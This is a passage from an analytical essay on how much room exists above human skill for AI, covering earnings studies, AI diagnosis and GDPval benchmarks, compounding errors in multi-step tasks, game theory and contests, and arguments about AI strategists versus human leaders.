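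The plateau doesn't appear in neighbouring Finland or Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the results of a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country. Ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, and men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top. Terviö's earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), compared Finland with Sweden using the same nine-point scale and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The two countries' curves look very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings and then diverge, which Terviö could not explain. The difference is more striking because Statistics Finland replaces the highest wages with a single typical value, which should hide some of the steepening in the Finnish data.

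The larger samples favour steady or rising returns, but even the Swedish plateau would be weak evidence about skill ceilings. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the highest earners are, and they attribute the plateau to family background and early success mattering more than ability at that level. If a lucky promotion doubles someone's pay, top earners may be no abler than the people below them, even though an abler person would do either job better. Pay is also a poor measure of some kinds of work. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

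### Why a spread among people can't reveal the ceiling

All this evidence comes from comparing people with one another. A wide spread in performance shows that skill matters within the human range, but not how close the best people come to the best possible performance. Scores on a spelling test can vary widely even when the best spellers get every word right. In complex jobs, the best workers may also have reached the limit, or they may be as far below it as professional Go players were in 2015.

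A narrow spread in people's scores is just as ambiguous. If someone read 10,000 random digits aloud once, every adult would be able to repeat about the same tiny part of the list, while a voice recorder could repeat all of it. Adults score alike on this task because they share a limitation, whereas careful tic-tac-toe players score alike because no better play is possible. The elite debaters in the persuasion experiments also scored alike, and AI still beat them.

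Fitting a straight line to the human scores doesn't help either, because we can't extend the line beyond the range of those scores. Each part of the Finnish army's test has 40 questions, so the test can't distinguish between someone who just manages to answer all 40 and a mind that finds them trivial.

### Machines against doctors

Researchers have compared people with machines at medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose tests. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second language model holds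 the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests.

MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. General physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the system cost a third to a half as much as the doctors, and that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from better underlying models.

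The lead is large, but it is not over the best doctors. According to both news reports, the doctors were generalists, and hospitals would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. A team would be the fairer comparison because no single specialist would know all 304 cases, but Microsoft did not test a team.

The scoring also limits what the result can show. The answer key consists of diagnoses that doctors reached with real patients, more time and whatever tests they needed. An AI that disagrees with the key is counted as wrong, so the best possible score is full agreement with the hospitals' conclusions. MAI-DxO's result therefore shows how much better than a general physician one can be at reaching those conclusions from a file. It leaves open whether anyone could diagnose patients whom hospitals never managed to diagnose, because a journal that publishes solved cases includes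 few such patients.

The emergency cases matter more to the skeptical argument because they are closer to ordinary work. If doctors really diagnosed only 47% of typical emergency patients correctly, that would be strong evidence against step 2 in medicine. But some of their errors in the simulation probably came from the format, because they worked from text, whereas they normally see, hear and examine their patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do any better, and that a hospital study is planned.

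A study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came a little closer to practice. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they gave an OpenAI model the cases of people already treated in the Boston hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from first assessment to admission. The model matched the doctors and often did better. Angelo (2026) reported the study in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, under a headline that included the words "We're already at the ceiling". A system can score 100% on a medical test long before it reaches the limit of what anyone could diagnose.

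Together, the two studies suggest that general physicians are probably not close to the best possible performance at diagnosis from written information. Looking things up raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which suggests that part of the gap is existing knowledge that no single doctor has in mind.

### Why "win or tie" stops at good enough

Unlike diagnoses, which are right or wrong, at least on paper, most professional work ends in a document, a plan or a design, and somebody has to judge how good it is. OpenAI built GDPval to measure this kind of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and other experts compare an AI's finished product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*).

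AI's score has risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists the first results, from autumn 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, while the older GPT-4o won or tied 12.4%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

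These scores show that AI can usually produce work that experts find at least as good as a professional's. Because they combine wins and ties, they can't show how much better the work could be, which is what the two sides disagree about. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of comparisons and won or tied the other 84.9%. If it had also won 15.1%, the remaining 69.8% would be ties. The AI and the professionals would then be equally good, and the many ties might mean that the tasks are saturated. If there were no ties, experts would have preferred the AI's work in 84.9% of comparisons.

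Even a "wins or ties" score of 100% would not show how much better a machine's work is than a professional's, or whether it is better at all. Two careful tic-tac-toe players always draw, so each scores 100% against the other. A machine would also score 100% if its reports were always slightly better than the professional's, or if they were always worth ten times as much.

The graders also limit what GDPval can measure. An expert comparing two slide decks can see whether each has the right figures and follows the instructions. If both do, the expert may call it a tie, even if one contains an idea that would save the client a lot of money, because nobody can tell from a deck alone whether its advice will work. Scores can therefore level off at what a professional recognizes as good enough, even on tasks where far better work is possible.

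One alternative is to score work against a fixed standard. Surge AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, took 100 tasks from the paperwork of ten professional fields, such as handling an insurance claim for hail damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, scored only 30.7%, which suggests that 84.9% on GDPval doesn't mean mastery of office work. But the professionals who wrote the tasks also graded them, so the top score still means work that a professional considers correct. Without other professionals' scores on the same tasks, we don't know how close people usually come to that score.

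OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a still newer model, reports other tests of professional work instead of GDPval. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. BenchCAD may soon have to be retired, while machines still have plenty of room to improve on AutomationBench. Neither score shows how much better than people machines could do the work.

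In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why better tests may not solve the problem. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because the answers are clear. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like real professional practice, so benchmarks exaggerate what AI will change. The same observation weakens step 2, because without an agreed way to score filings, nobody can show that lawyers already write them nearly as well as possible.

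### Sorting the tasks

No one has measured how much room for improvement there is in a representative sample of jobs. For each task, we can still ask whether anyone knows what the best result looks like, whether people reach it, and what stops them when they don't. The answers below are judgements about the quality of the work, not its speed or cost.

| Task | Room above skilled people | Reason |
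|---|---|---|
| Adding up a column of figures | Saturated | There is one right answer, and a careful person finds it |
| Sorting legal requests by area of law | Saturated or close to it | The categories are clear, and a trained person rarely mistakes them |
| Deciding an insurance claim under a written policy | Partly open | People overlook clauses, but nobody can do better than the correct decision |
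| Diagnosing a patient from a case file | Partly open | Generalists miss a great deal, but some files lack the deciding fact |
| Preparing a legal filing | Open, by an unknown amount | No agreed score exists, and the strategy can always be different |
| Inventing a drug or a device | Wide open | Nobody knows the best possible result, and each discovery makes others possible |
| Proving new theorems | Wide open | Machines have found proofs that people had missed for decades |

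The two sides could most usefully measure performance on the insurance claim and the diagnosis. Accuracy on both tasks can't exceed 100%, so a machine can't beat the best people by more than their error rate. If a team of specialists already got 95% of the hard cases right, no machine could beat it by more than five percentage points, although five points of missed diagnoses could matter a great deal to patients. Some of those errors would also be unavoidable for anyone working from the same file.

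Mathematics is at the wide-open end, and the evidence is of the same kind that KataGo gave about Go. According to OpenAI, Astra had already helped solve long-standing mathematical problems before its release, so mathematicians had not reached the ceiling on those problems. Software is harder to place. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which suggests a ceiling, but its usefulness has no obvious limit. Writing more code is also not the same as releasing more software.

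People may spend far more of their working hours on tasks near the top of this table than on inventing drugs. But even in the simplest jobs Hunter and colleagues studied, the best of 100 people would produce about 50% more than the average. If the work can't be done any better, the extra output must come from doing more of it or making fewer mistakes.

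## Hard tasks built from easy steps

Most projects are *compound tasks*, made of many smaller steps whose results depend on one another. A compound task can have plenty of headroom even if its steps have almost none. Sorting tasks one at a time misses this, and so does step 3 of the skeptical argument, which claims that how well an agent does individual tasks determines what it can achieve.

A small change to tic-tac-toe produces this effect. Suppose an adult knows the eight rules but loses one game in 100, on average, through a lapse in concentration. Against a careful opponent, this player averages 0.495 points per game, so close to the maximum of 0.5 that the task would seem saturated. But if the task is to play 100 games in a row without a loss, the adult succeeds 37% of the time, while a simple program that never makes a mistake succeeds every time.

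### How small errors multiply

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A machine that raised the success rate on each of 100 steps from 99% to 99.9% would be less than 1% better at a single step, but about two and a half times as likely to finish the job. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the longest chain that succeeds half the time has about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that chain ten times as long.

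The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. Leaving out capital, the output of a firm whose product takes *n* tasks, with one worker for each, is

*Y* = *nB* · *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ.

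Here *B* is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in 20 or someone who always takes 5% off the value. If *q* halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, however well everyone else works.

Kremer wanted to explain why productivity differs so much between countries. He cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills, in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers using the same equipment. A sixfold difference in skill seems implausible, but if making cloth took 20 tasks whose qualities multiplied, workers only 9% better at each task would produce about six times as much. Kremer accepts that such patterns can have other causes, so the model shows how small differences in skill could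 have this effect, not how often they do.

The number of steps in a task depends partly on how you describe it. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with a quality of about 0.99 each. This is a problem for a skeptic who defends step 2 with small tasks. A project that fails 63% of the time looks nearly saturated if you divide it into 100 steps and score each one, and more so if you divide it into 1,000. It therefore proves little to show that people are near the ceiling on each step, unless somebody wants the steps for their own sake.

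The multiplication applies only where one failure spoils the rest. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts these O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers provide as much labour as one excellent worker. A fruit picker who drops one apple in 100 still delivers 99% of the crop, so a perfect picker would add only 1%.

### Why checking helps, and when it doesn't

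A skeptic can object that people check their work, which keeps errors from piling up. If someone makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong. A 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%, and the room for improvement shrinks from about 63 percentage points to 10.

A second check that also caught nine errors in ten would leave only one percentage point of room for improvement, but only if the second checker didn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. If nobody on the team would recognize one mistake in 20, at least 0.05% of steps would stay wrong however often they checked, and a 100-step task would succeed at most about 95% of the time. Professional Go players shared mistakes of this kind for decades.

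How much mistakes matter also depends on when the worker notices them. If the worker notices each failure at once and repeats the step, 100 steps at 99% take about 101 attempts, so a perfect agent would save only about one. If a failure shows only at the end and the worker has to start again, the job takes about 273 steps on average. Kremer's example of early checking is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. A shuttle crew can't start again after a failed launch. There is therefore the most room for better reliability in work where mistakes stay hidden or can't be undone.

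Checking takes time too, so an agent that needs less checking has an advantage even if the finished work is no better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI does the three middle steps in one go, the data scientist checks only the report. The researchers assume that this takes no more effort than checking the report would if the AI had only drafted it. Having the AI do more steps in a row saves checks but makes a mistake more likely.

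If an AI gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time and repeats whatever fails, a person who checks after every step makes about 14 checks on average, and one who checks only the final result makes about 35. At 90% per step, the averages are about 11 and 3. These figures ignore the AI's own time. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may save little for some time and then a great deal, once it becomes worthwhile to have AI do longer chains of steps. Their data on how people use AI fit the theory, since AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than chance would produce. For most occupations they used a language model to work out the order of the steps, but they found the same pattern in business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order.

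People can benefit from this too. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. A person with good tools may therefore get much closer to the ceiling for the whole job than a person without them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

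People choose projects that suit their error rates, so a high success rate on today's projects doesn't show that reliability has stopped mattering. In another version of Kremer's model, firms decide how complex to make their products. More complex products are worth more per task if everything goes right, but they can fail in more ways, so firms with more reliable workers make aircraft and the others make textiles. Suppose the value per task grows in proportion to *n*^0.1. The best number of tasks is then 0.1/(−ln *q*), which is about 10 for workers with a quality of 0.99 and about 100 for workers with a quality of 0.999. Both groups succeed about 90% of the time, so nobody could tell from their success rates which was more reliable, but the second group produces 26% more per person. If the value per task grew with the square root of *n*, the second group would produce about three times as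 much.

### Nine linked boards

A task can also be harder than its steps because the best choice at one step depends on the choices at others. Suppose a plan has ten steps with five options each. If the steps are independent, a planner compares 50 options in all. If every choice affects the others, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, plans to compare, which would take 113 days at one plan per second.

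Ultimate tic-tac-toe adds this kind of dependence to a game that children can master. Players use nine ordinary boards arranged in a three-by-three grid, with 81 squares in all. A player who wins a small board by the usual rules claims its place in the grid, and the first player to claim three places in a line wins the game. The square a player marks also decides where the opponent must play next. If X marks the top-right square of any small board, O has to play on the top-right board. Under the standard rules, a player sent to a board that is full or already won may play on any other open board.

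A single board has 19,683 configurations, so nine boards considered separately have 177,147. Combined, they have 19,683⁹, or about 4 × 10³⁸, though many of these can't arise in play.

Following the eight rules for ordinary tic-tac-toe can lose a game of ultimate tic-tac-toe. Suppose X can win the top-left board, though not yet the game, by marking its top-right square. Under the first rule, X should do so. But this sends O to the top-right board, and if O can win that board and already holds the two below it, O completes the right-hand column and wins the game. Losing a small board can also be a good idea. The centre board lies on four of the eight lines on the large board, while an edge board lies on only two. In the strategic puzzles collected in *Puzzle Generation for Ultimate-Tic-Tac-Toe* (Zirkelbach and Sadikov, 2024), the most common theme was giving up an edge board to gain control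 of the centre. In one position, the strongest freely available program preferred such a move, while a simpler program that searched 12 moves ahead ranked it last.

These choices leave room for many levels of skill. Zirkelbach and Sadikov built nine Ultimate tic-tac-toe programs, each of which beat the one below it over 100 games. The strongest free program scored 27 points out of 30 against the best of the nine. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the series would end at the first program that played perfectly, because no other program could beat it. Good programs consistently beat people at Ultimate tic-tac-toe, but few people have studied the game seriously, and it has no established ratings for human players. Some of the programs' lead may reflect people's lack of practice.

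Mathematicians have proved who wins only under slightly different rules. In *At Most 43 Moves, At Least 29*, Bertholon, Géraud–Stewart and colleagues (2020) studied a version in which a player who is sent to a board must play there as long as it has a free square, even if someone has already won it. In that version the first player, X, can always win within 43 moves, counting both players' moves, and O can always make the game last at least 29.

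X wins by sacrificing the most valuable board, the centre one. X opens in its centre square, so O has to play on that board too. Wherever O plays, X is sent to another board and takes the centre square there, which sends O back to the centre board. After 16 moves, O has filled the rest of the centre board and won it, but X holds the centre squares of seven other boards. X then confines O to two opposite boards in a similar way, while completing lines through those centre squares on the others. SwirlyMyself's *Ultimate Tic Tac Toe is always won by X* (2013) had already described such a strategy. The blogger, Joachim Breitner, explained in a comment that the rule closing a won board was added later because of this strategy.

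That rule breaks the trick, because the centre board closes as soon as O wins it. Nobody seems to have solved the standard game. Made of Bugs' *Towards solving Ultimate Tic Tac Toe* describes a programmer's intermittent work over a few months in 2020, which didn't solve it, and Zirkelbach and Sadikov wrote in 2024 that brute-force search still couldn't. Both versions have the same 81 squares, yet in the version without that rule, a person who learns a short routine can play first as well as any machine. A huge number of possible plans doesn't guarantee room for more than human skill, since a simple rule may pick out a winning plan.

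### Sums of simple games

Parts can be hard to combine even when a move in one puts no restriction on the others. In a *sum* of separate games, a player moves by choosing any one of the games and making a move in it. Morris (1981), in *Playing disjunctive sums is polynomial space complete*, proved that playing a sum perfectly can be extremely hard even if every game in it is trivial. His result puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve without its memory use exploding as the problem grows. No one knows a method for such problems whose running time doesn't explode, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Morris concluded that there is probably no practical way to work out a strategy for the whole from knowledge of its parts.

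The hard part is deciding where to move first. Suppose that in region A, whoever moves first gains 5 points. In region B, you can gain 4 points with a move that also threatens to win 20 more, so your opponent has to respond. If you start with B, you can take A after your opponent responds, for a total of 9. If you start with A because it gains more points, your opponent moves in B, you get nothing there, and you end up with 5. This is easy to see with two regions, but with 50, each containing threats of a different size, a player may understand every region completely and still not know which to play in first.

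Go games often end this way, with the board divided into regions that no longer affect one another. Wolfe (2002) proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that these endings are at least as hard as the problems in Morris's class, even though each region is simple on its own. According to Wolfe, Laura Yedwab had already shown that sums remain this hard even when no game in them lasts more than two moves.

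### Small advantages

Some skeptics argue that, because of computational difficulty, even a very capable AI would achieve little more than people do. They reason that most important problems are so hard that a better agent can solve only slightly larger ones, for slightly greater rewards, with little effect in the long run. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, disputes every part of this argument. Two of its objections concern how a small gain on one step of a compound task can become a large gain overall.

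Rewards don't have to be proportional to performance. A shipping company's profit is only a few percent of its revenue, so removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would give it a major advantage. If a company earns 3% on its sales and cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by about a third.

The other objection is that advantages accumulate. Gwern mentions an investor who earns one percentage point more each year. At 7% a year, money grows about 15-fold in 40 years, and at 8% about 22-fold. Scientific output may likewise depend on factors that multiply, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, so that someone 10% better on each of five factors produces 61% more. Go offers some evidence. Professionals made small gains per move after learning from programs, and these could add up to a large advantage by the end of the opening.

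Gwern's chess example is less persuasive. At its 2016 strength, the program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But 94% is already a huge advantage. A player who won 52% of games, with no draws, would win only about 54% of five-game matches, and would need a match of about 1,000 games to be 90% sure of winning. Small advantages become decisive only when there are many chances to use them. Most of Gwern's examples come from competition or compound growth, where small differences matter most. They disprove the claim that small gains must have small effects, but they don't show how often small gains have large ones. For Grace's fork or Jones's foolproof jobs, a small improvement has only a small effect.

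### Hard for everyone

Combining easy steps can make a task harder without leaving room for a more capable agent to do better. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of failing for reasons nobody could foresee or prevent, the best possible agent succeeds 37% of the time, the same as a careful person, so the headroom is zero. If a fifth of those failures are preventable, a perfect agent succeeds 45% of the time, and the headroom is eight points. It would be 63 points if all of them were preventable. If a single step fails half the time whatever anyone does, the whole project succeeds at most half the time, however reliable the other steps become.

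The theorems about sums of games also apply to machines. They make it unlikely that any practical program could play every such sum perfectly, so they suggest that there is room above human play but don't show that a machine could use it. They also concern the worst cases, and good approximations may be easy to find. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is also notoriously hard, but according to Gwern, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Even a perfect route would be at most about one part in 2,000 shorter.

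Gwern argues against skeptics that computational difficulty can't show that people are near the limit of possible skill. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, and two agents that face the same growth can still differ enormously in how well they play. Go programs, for example, face the same difficulties as people and play far better. Computational difficulty can't show that people are far from the limit either.

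Whether more care could keep the whole task from failing depends on the cause of the failure. If a drug trial fails because someone mixed up the doses, a more careful agent could have saved it, but more care in running the trial wouldn't have helped if the drug doesn't work.

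## Contests, where performance is relative

In a *strategic domain*, the result depends on what other agents choose in response. A rival law firm or a chess opponent may cancel an improvement by improving too, whereas a drug trial has no such opponent. The room for greater skill in a strategic domain therefore depends on the opponent as well as the task.

### A strategy that nobody can beat

Zermelo's theorem guarantees that tic-tac-toe and chess have a best possible result, but it doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, in which both players choose at the same moment. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a broader theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite number of strategies. Every such game has a value, *v*. One player can average at least *v* whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can stop that player from averaging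 more. Perfect play may mean choosing at random, with the right probabilities. If the rules treat both players alike, *v* is zero, so nobody can beat a perfect player on average.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If you roll a die to choose each move with equal probability, you win a third of the time, draw a third and lose a third, whatever your opponent does. Your average score is therefore 0, even against a far more intelligent person or machine that knows your method.

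The die has a drawback. It also averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, whom paper would beat every time. Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, your opponent will play rock, paper or scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. On average,

- rock earns *s* − *p*,
- paper earns *r* − *s*,
- scissors earns *p* − *r*.

These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3. A good enough predictor can therefore win on average against any opponent except one who plays perfectly, whom nobody can beat on average.

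People often depart from the equilibrium strategy in rock–scissors–paper. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) had volunteers play 300 rounds against a program that learned to predict each person's next move from the last two moves on each side. The 298 players who seemed to be paying attention lost an average of 15.4 more rounds than they won. Their results had a standard deviation of 28 rounds, about twice what chance would produce, so some people were much easier to predict than others. Arai and colleagues think that people imitate randomness by switching every few rounds between simple rules, such as repeating a move that has just won. After a switch, players did sharply better for a while, because the program had learned a habit they had just dropped.

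*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that was tested on 52 students and beat more than 95% of them over 300 rounds. One student won 47 rounds and lost 198. The program ran several predictors at once, each looking back over a different number of rounds, and followed whichever had done best recently. The students played rock slightly too often, about 107 times in 300, compared with 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. Always playing paper would have gained only nine or ten rounds against the average student. In the 11 games with ten predictors, the program led by 36 rounds on average, so most of its advantage probably came from patterns in the order of the students' moves. A larger lead was possible against these students. The predictor that looked back four rounds would have led by about 48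 on its own, though nobody could have known in advance to choose it.

People can also exploit an opponent's habits, at least simple ones. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025) describes earlier work in which people learned to beat computer opponents that followed simple patterns but often struggled against those that followed more complex ones.

Chess, like tic-tac-toe, has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows it, so programs can keep winning against people. Extra skill helps less as both sides approach perfect play. In correspondence chess, for example, well-equipped players draw nearly all their games.

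Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't extend to three players. Suppose three people each call heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them £1. If all three choose at random, they break even on average. If two of them secretly agree to make the same random call, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of £1 a round, which no skill can prevent. Contests in business and politics usually have more than two sides, which can form alliances.

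### More wins, same total

Grace expects a lot of headroom in competitive tasks because better performance doesn't bring diminishing returns as long as the opponent keeps taking back what you have just won. In another sense these tasks have no headroom, because the total to be won stays the same. She imagines a future in which incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defence attorneys "and everything is as it was".

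Suppose two companies are fighting over £1 million in court, and the first side's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* measure the quality of each side's legal work. Equal lawyers give each side a 50% chance. If the first company finds lawyers ten times as good, its chance rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and that increase is worth about £410,000 on average. If its rival then hires equally good lawyers, both are back at 50%. Both sides now have far better lawyers, but the companies still share the same £1 million, minus any extra fees.

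Contests support the skeptic if "adds little" in step 4 of the argument means that greater intelligence would add little to what the world produces, but they are evidence against step 4 if it means that a more intelligent agent couldn't get much further ahead of people. The second company recovered its position only because it could hire equally good lawyers. If only one side has the better lawyers, it keeps its 91%.

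Contests also affect people who aren't competing. Better arguments on both sides might help a court reach the right verdict more often, which would benefit the public even if each side won as often as before. Drug companies in the same market compete for a fixed number of patients, but the patients gain from a better drug.

Small differences in skill can also bring very large differences in reward. Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Audiences don't regard several mediocre singers as a substitute for one outstanding singer, and a recording costs about as much to make for a thousand listeners as for a million. When both conditions hold, the best performers can serve most of the market and earn far more than rivals who are only slightly less talented.

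We can adapt the lawyers' formula to show this. Let the first product's share of the market be *a*ᵏ/(*a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ), where *a* and *b* are the quality of the two products and *k* measures how strongly buyers favour the better one. If one product is 2% better, it gets 50.5% of the market when *k* is 1 and 88% when *k* is 100.

Because of Rosen's effect, a low skill ceiling is weaker evidence that the advantage from greater skill will be small. If Grace's fork is already 95% as good as possible, diners gain little from a perfect one, but the maker of the perfect fork might still take most of the market. AI fits Rosen's conditions unusually well, because a developer can copy a program for every customer, while the best surgeon can operate on only a few patients a day. However, we can't infer the size of the improvement from the size of the reward. A program that took all the work from human translators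 might be much better than them or only slightly better.

### Looking further ahead

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that greater intelligence helps less in contests that last for years. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), they accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they argued that its advantage would be largest in short-term work, such as designing a bridge, because others can judge the result on its own merits. By contrast, nobody can be confident that a company's strategy for the next decade is good until the company has tried it. They expected an "AI engineer" to be much more useful than an "AI CEO".

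Their reason is that prediction gets harder further into the future, until even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule. Suppose two forecasters start with measurement errors of 1 and 0.1, the errors double every two days, and a guess based on the long-run average is always off by 100.

| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
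| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 13 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

As forecasts look further ahead, the better forecaster's advantage grows at first and then vanishes. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* similarly argued that extra intelligence helps most at intermediate time horizons, where good predictions are possible but hard. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore needs an estimate of where that middle range lies. If it extends to ten years for strategic questions, a better planner could have a large advantage at running companies. The range is days for weather, but nobody has measured it for business or war.

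Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that chaos is the wrong model. A chaotic system that stays within a limited range, like the weather, loses all trace of its starting point. Wealth and technology have kept growing and are far from any physical limit, so an early advantage needn't disappear. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends and the rest is noise, so complicated reasoning still gains little.

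Barak's reply is convincing about predicting a trend but much less so about changing one. Gwern's investor, who earns one percentage point more each year, may be no better at predicting the economy 40 years ahead but still ends up much richer. Long-term plans also don't always need long-term predictions. A ship can cross an ocean with forecasts that are good for only a few days if its crew adjusts course with each new one.

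Barak and Edelman could accept both points, because they compare an AI strategist with people who use short-term AI, and those people can change course too. Their case then depends on whether a human strategist with good tools can keep up with an AI that makes its own decisions. Chess is an unfavourable precedent. They mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since Google DeepMind released AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, presumably because the person would add nothing. They argue that the world is less predictable than chess, so elaborate plans matter less. That would shrink the AI's lead without giving the human strategist any particular advantage.

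### Are leaders unusually clever?

Barak and Edelman also argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above average. They cite a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues in which Swedish male leaders scored much lower than that on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
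|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman doubt that the companies are making a mistake, since companies that pay so much would presumably hire cleverer people if it helped.

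That argument is in tension with their claim that nobody can judge a long-term strategy until it has run its course. If they are right about strategies, boards can't easily tell whether a cleverer executive would do better, so hiring decisions are weak evidence of what the job rewards. Boards may also have few very clever candidates to choose from. According to Science Norway, the economist Samuli Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the most able people don't think the pay makes up for the job's pressure and uncertainty.

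*Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and traits that army psychologists judged from an interview, such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The interview score was the best predictor of who became a chief executive.

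These results give some support to both sides. Among chief executives, each trait had a nearly straight-line relation with pay and company size, which is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering at some point. But the relation was weak. More than a hundred times as many managers had better trait combinations than the median large-company chief executive but did not get such a job in those seven years. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that comes with running a large company. Grace cites similar evidence that, in a wider population, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

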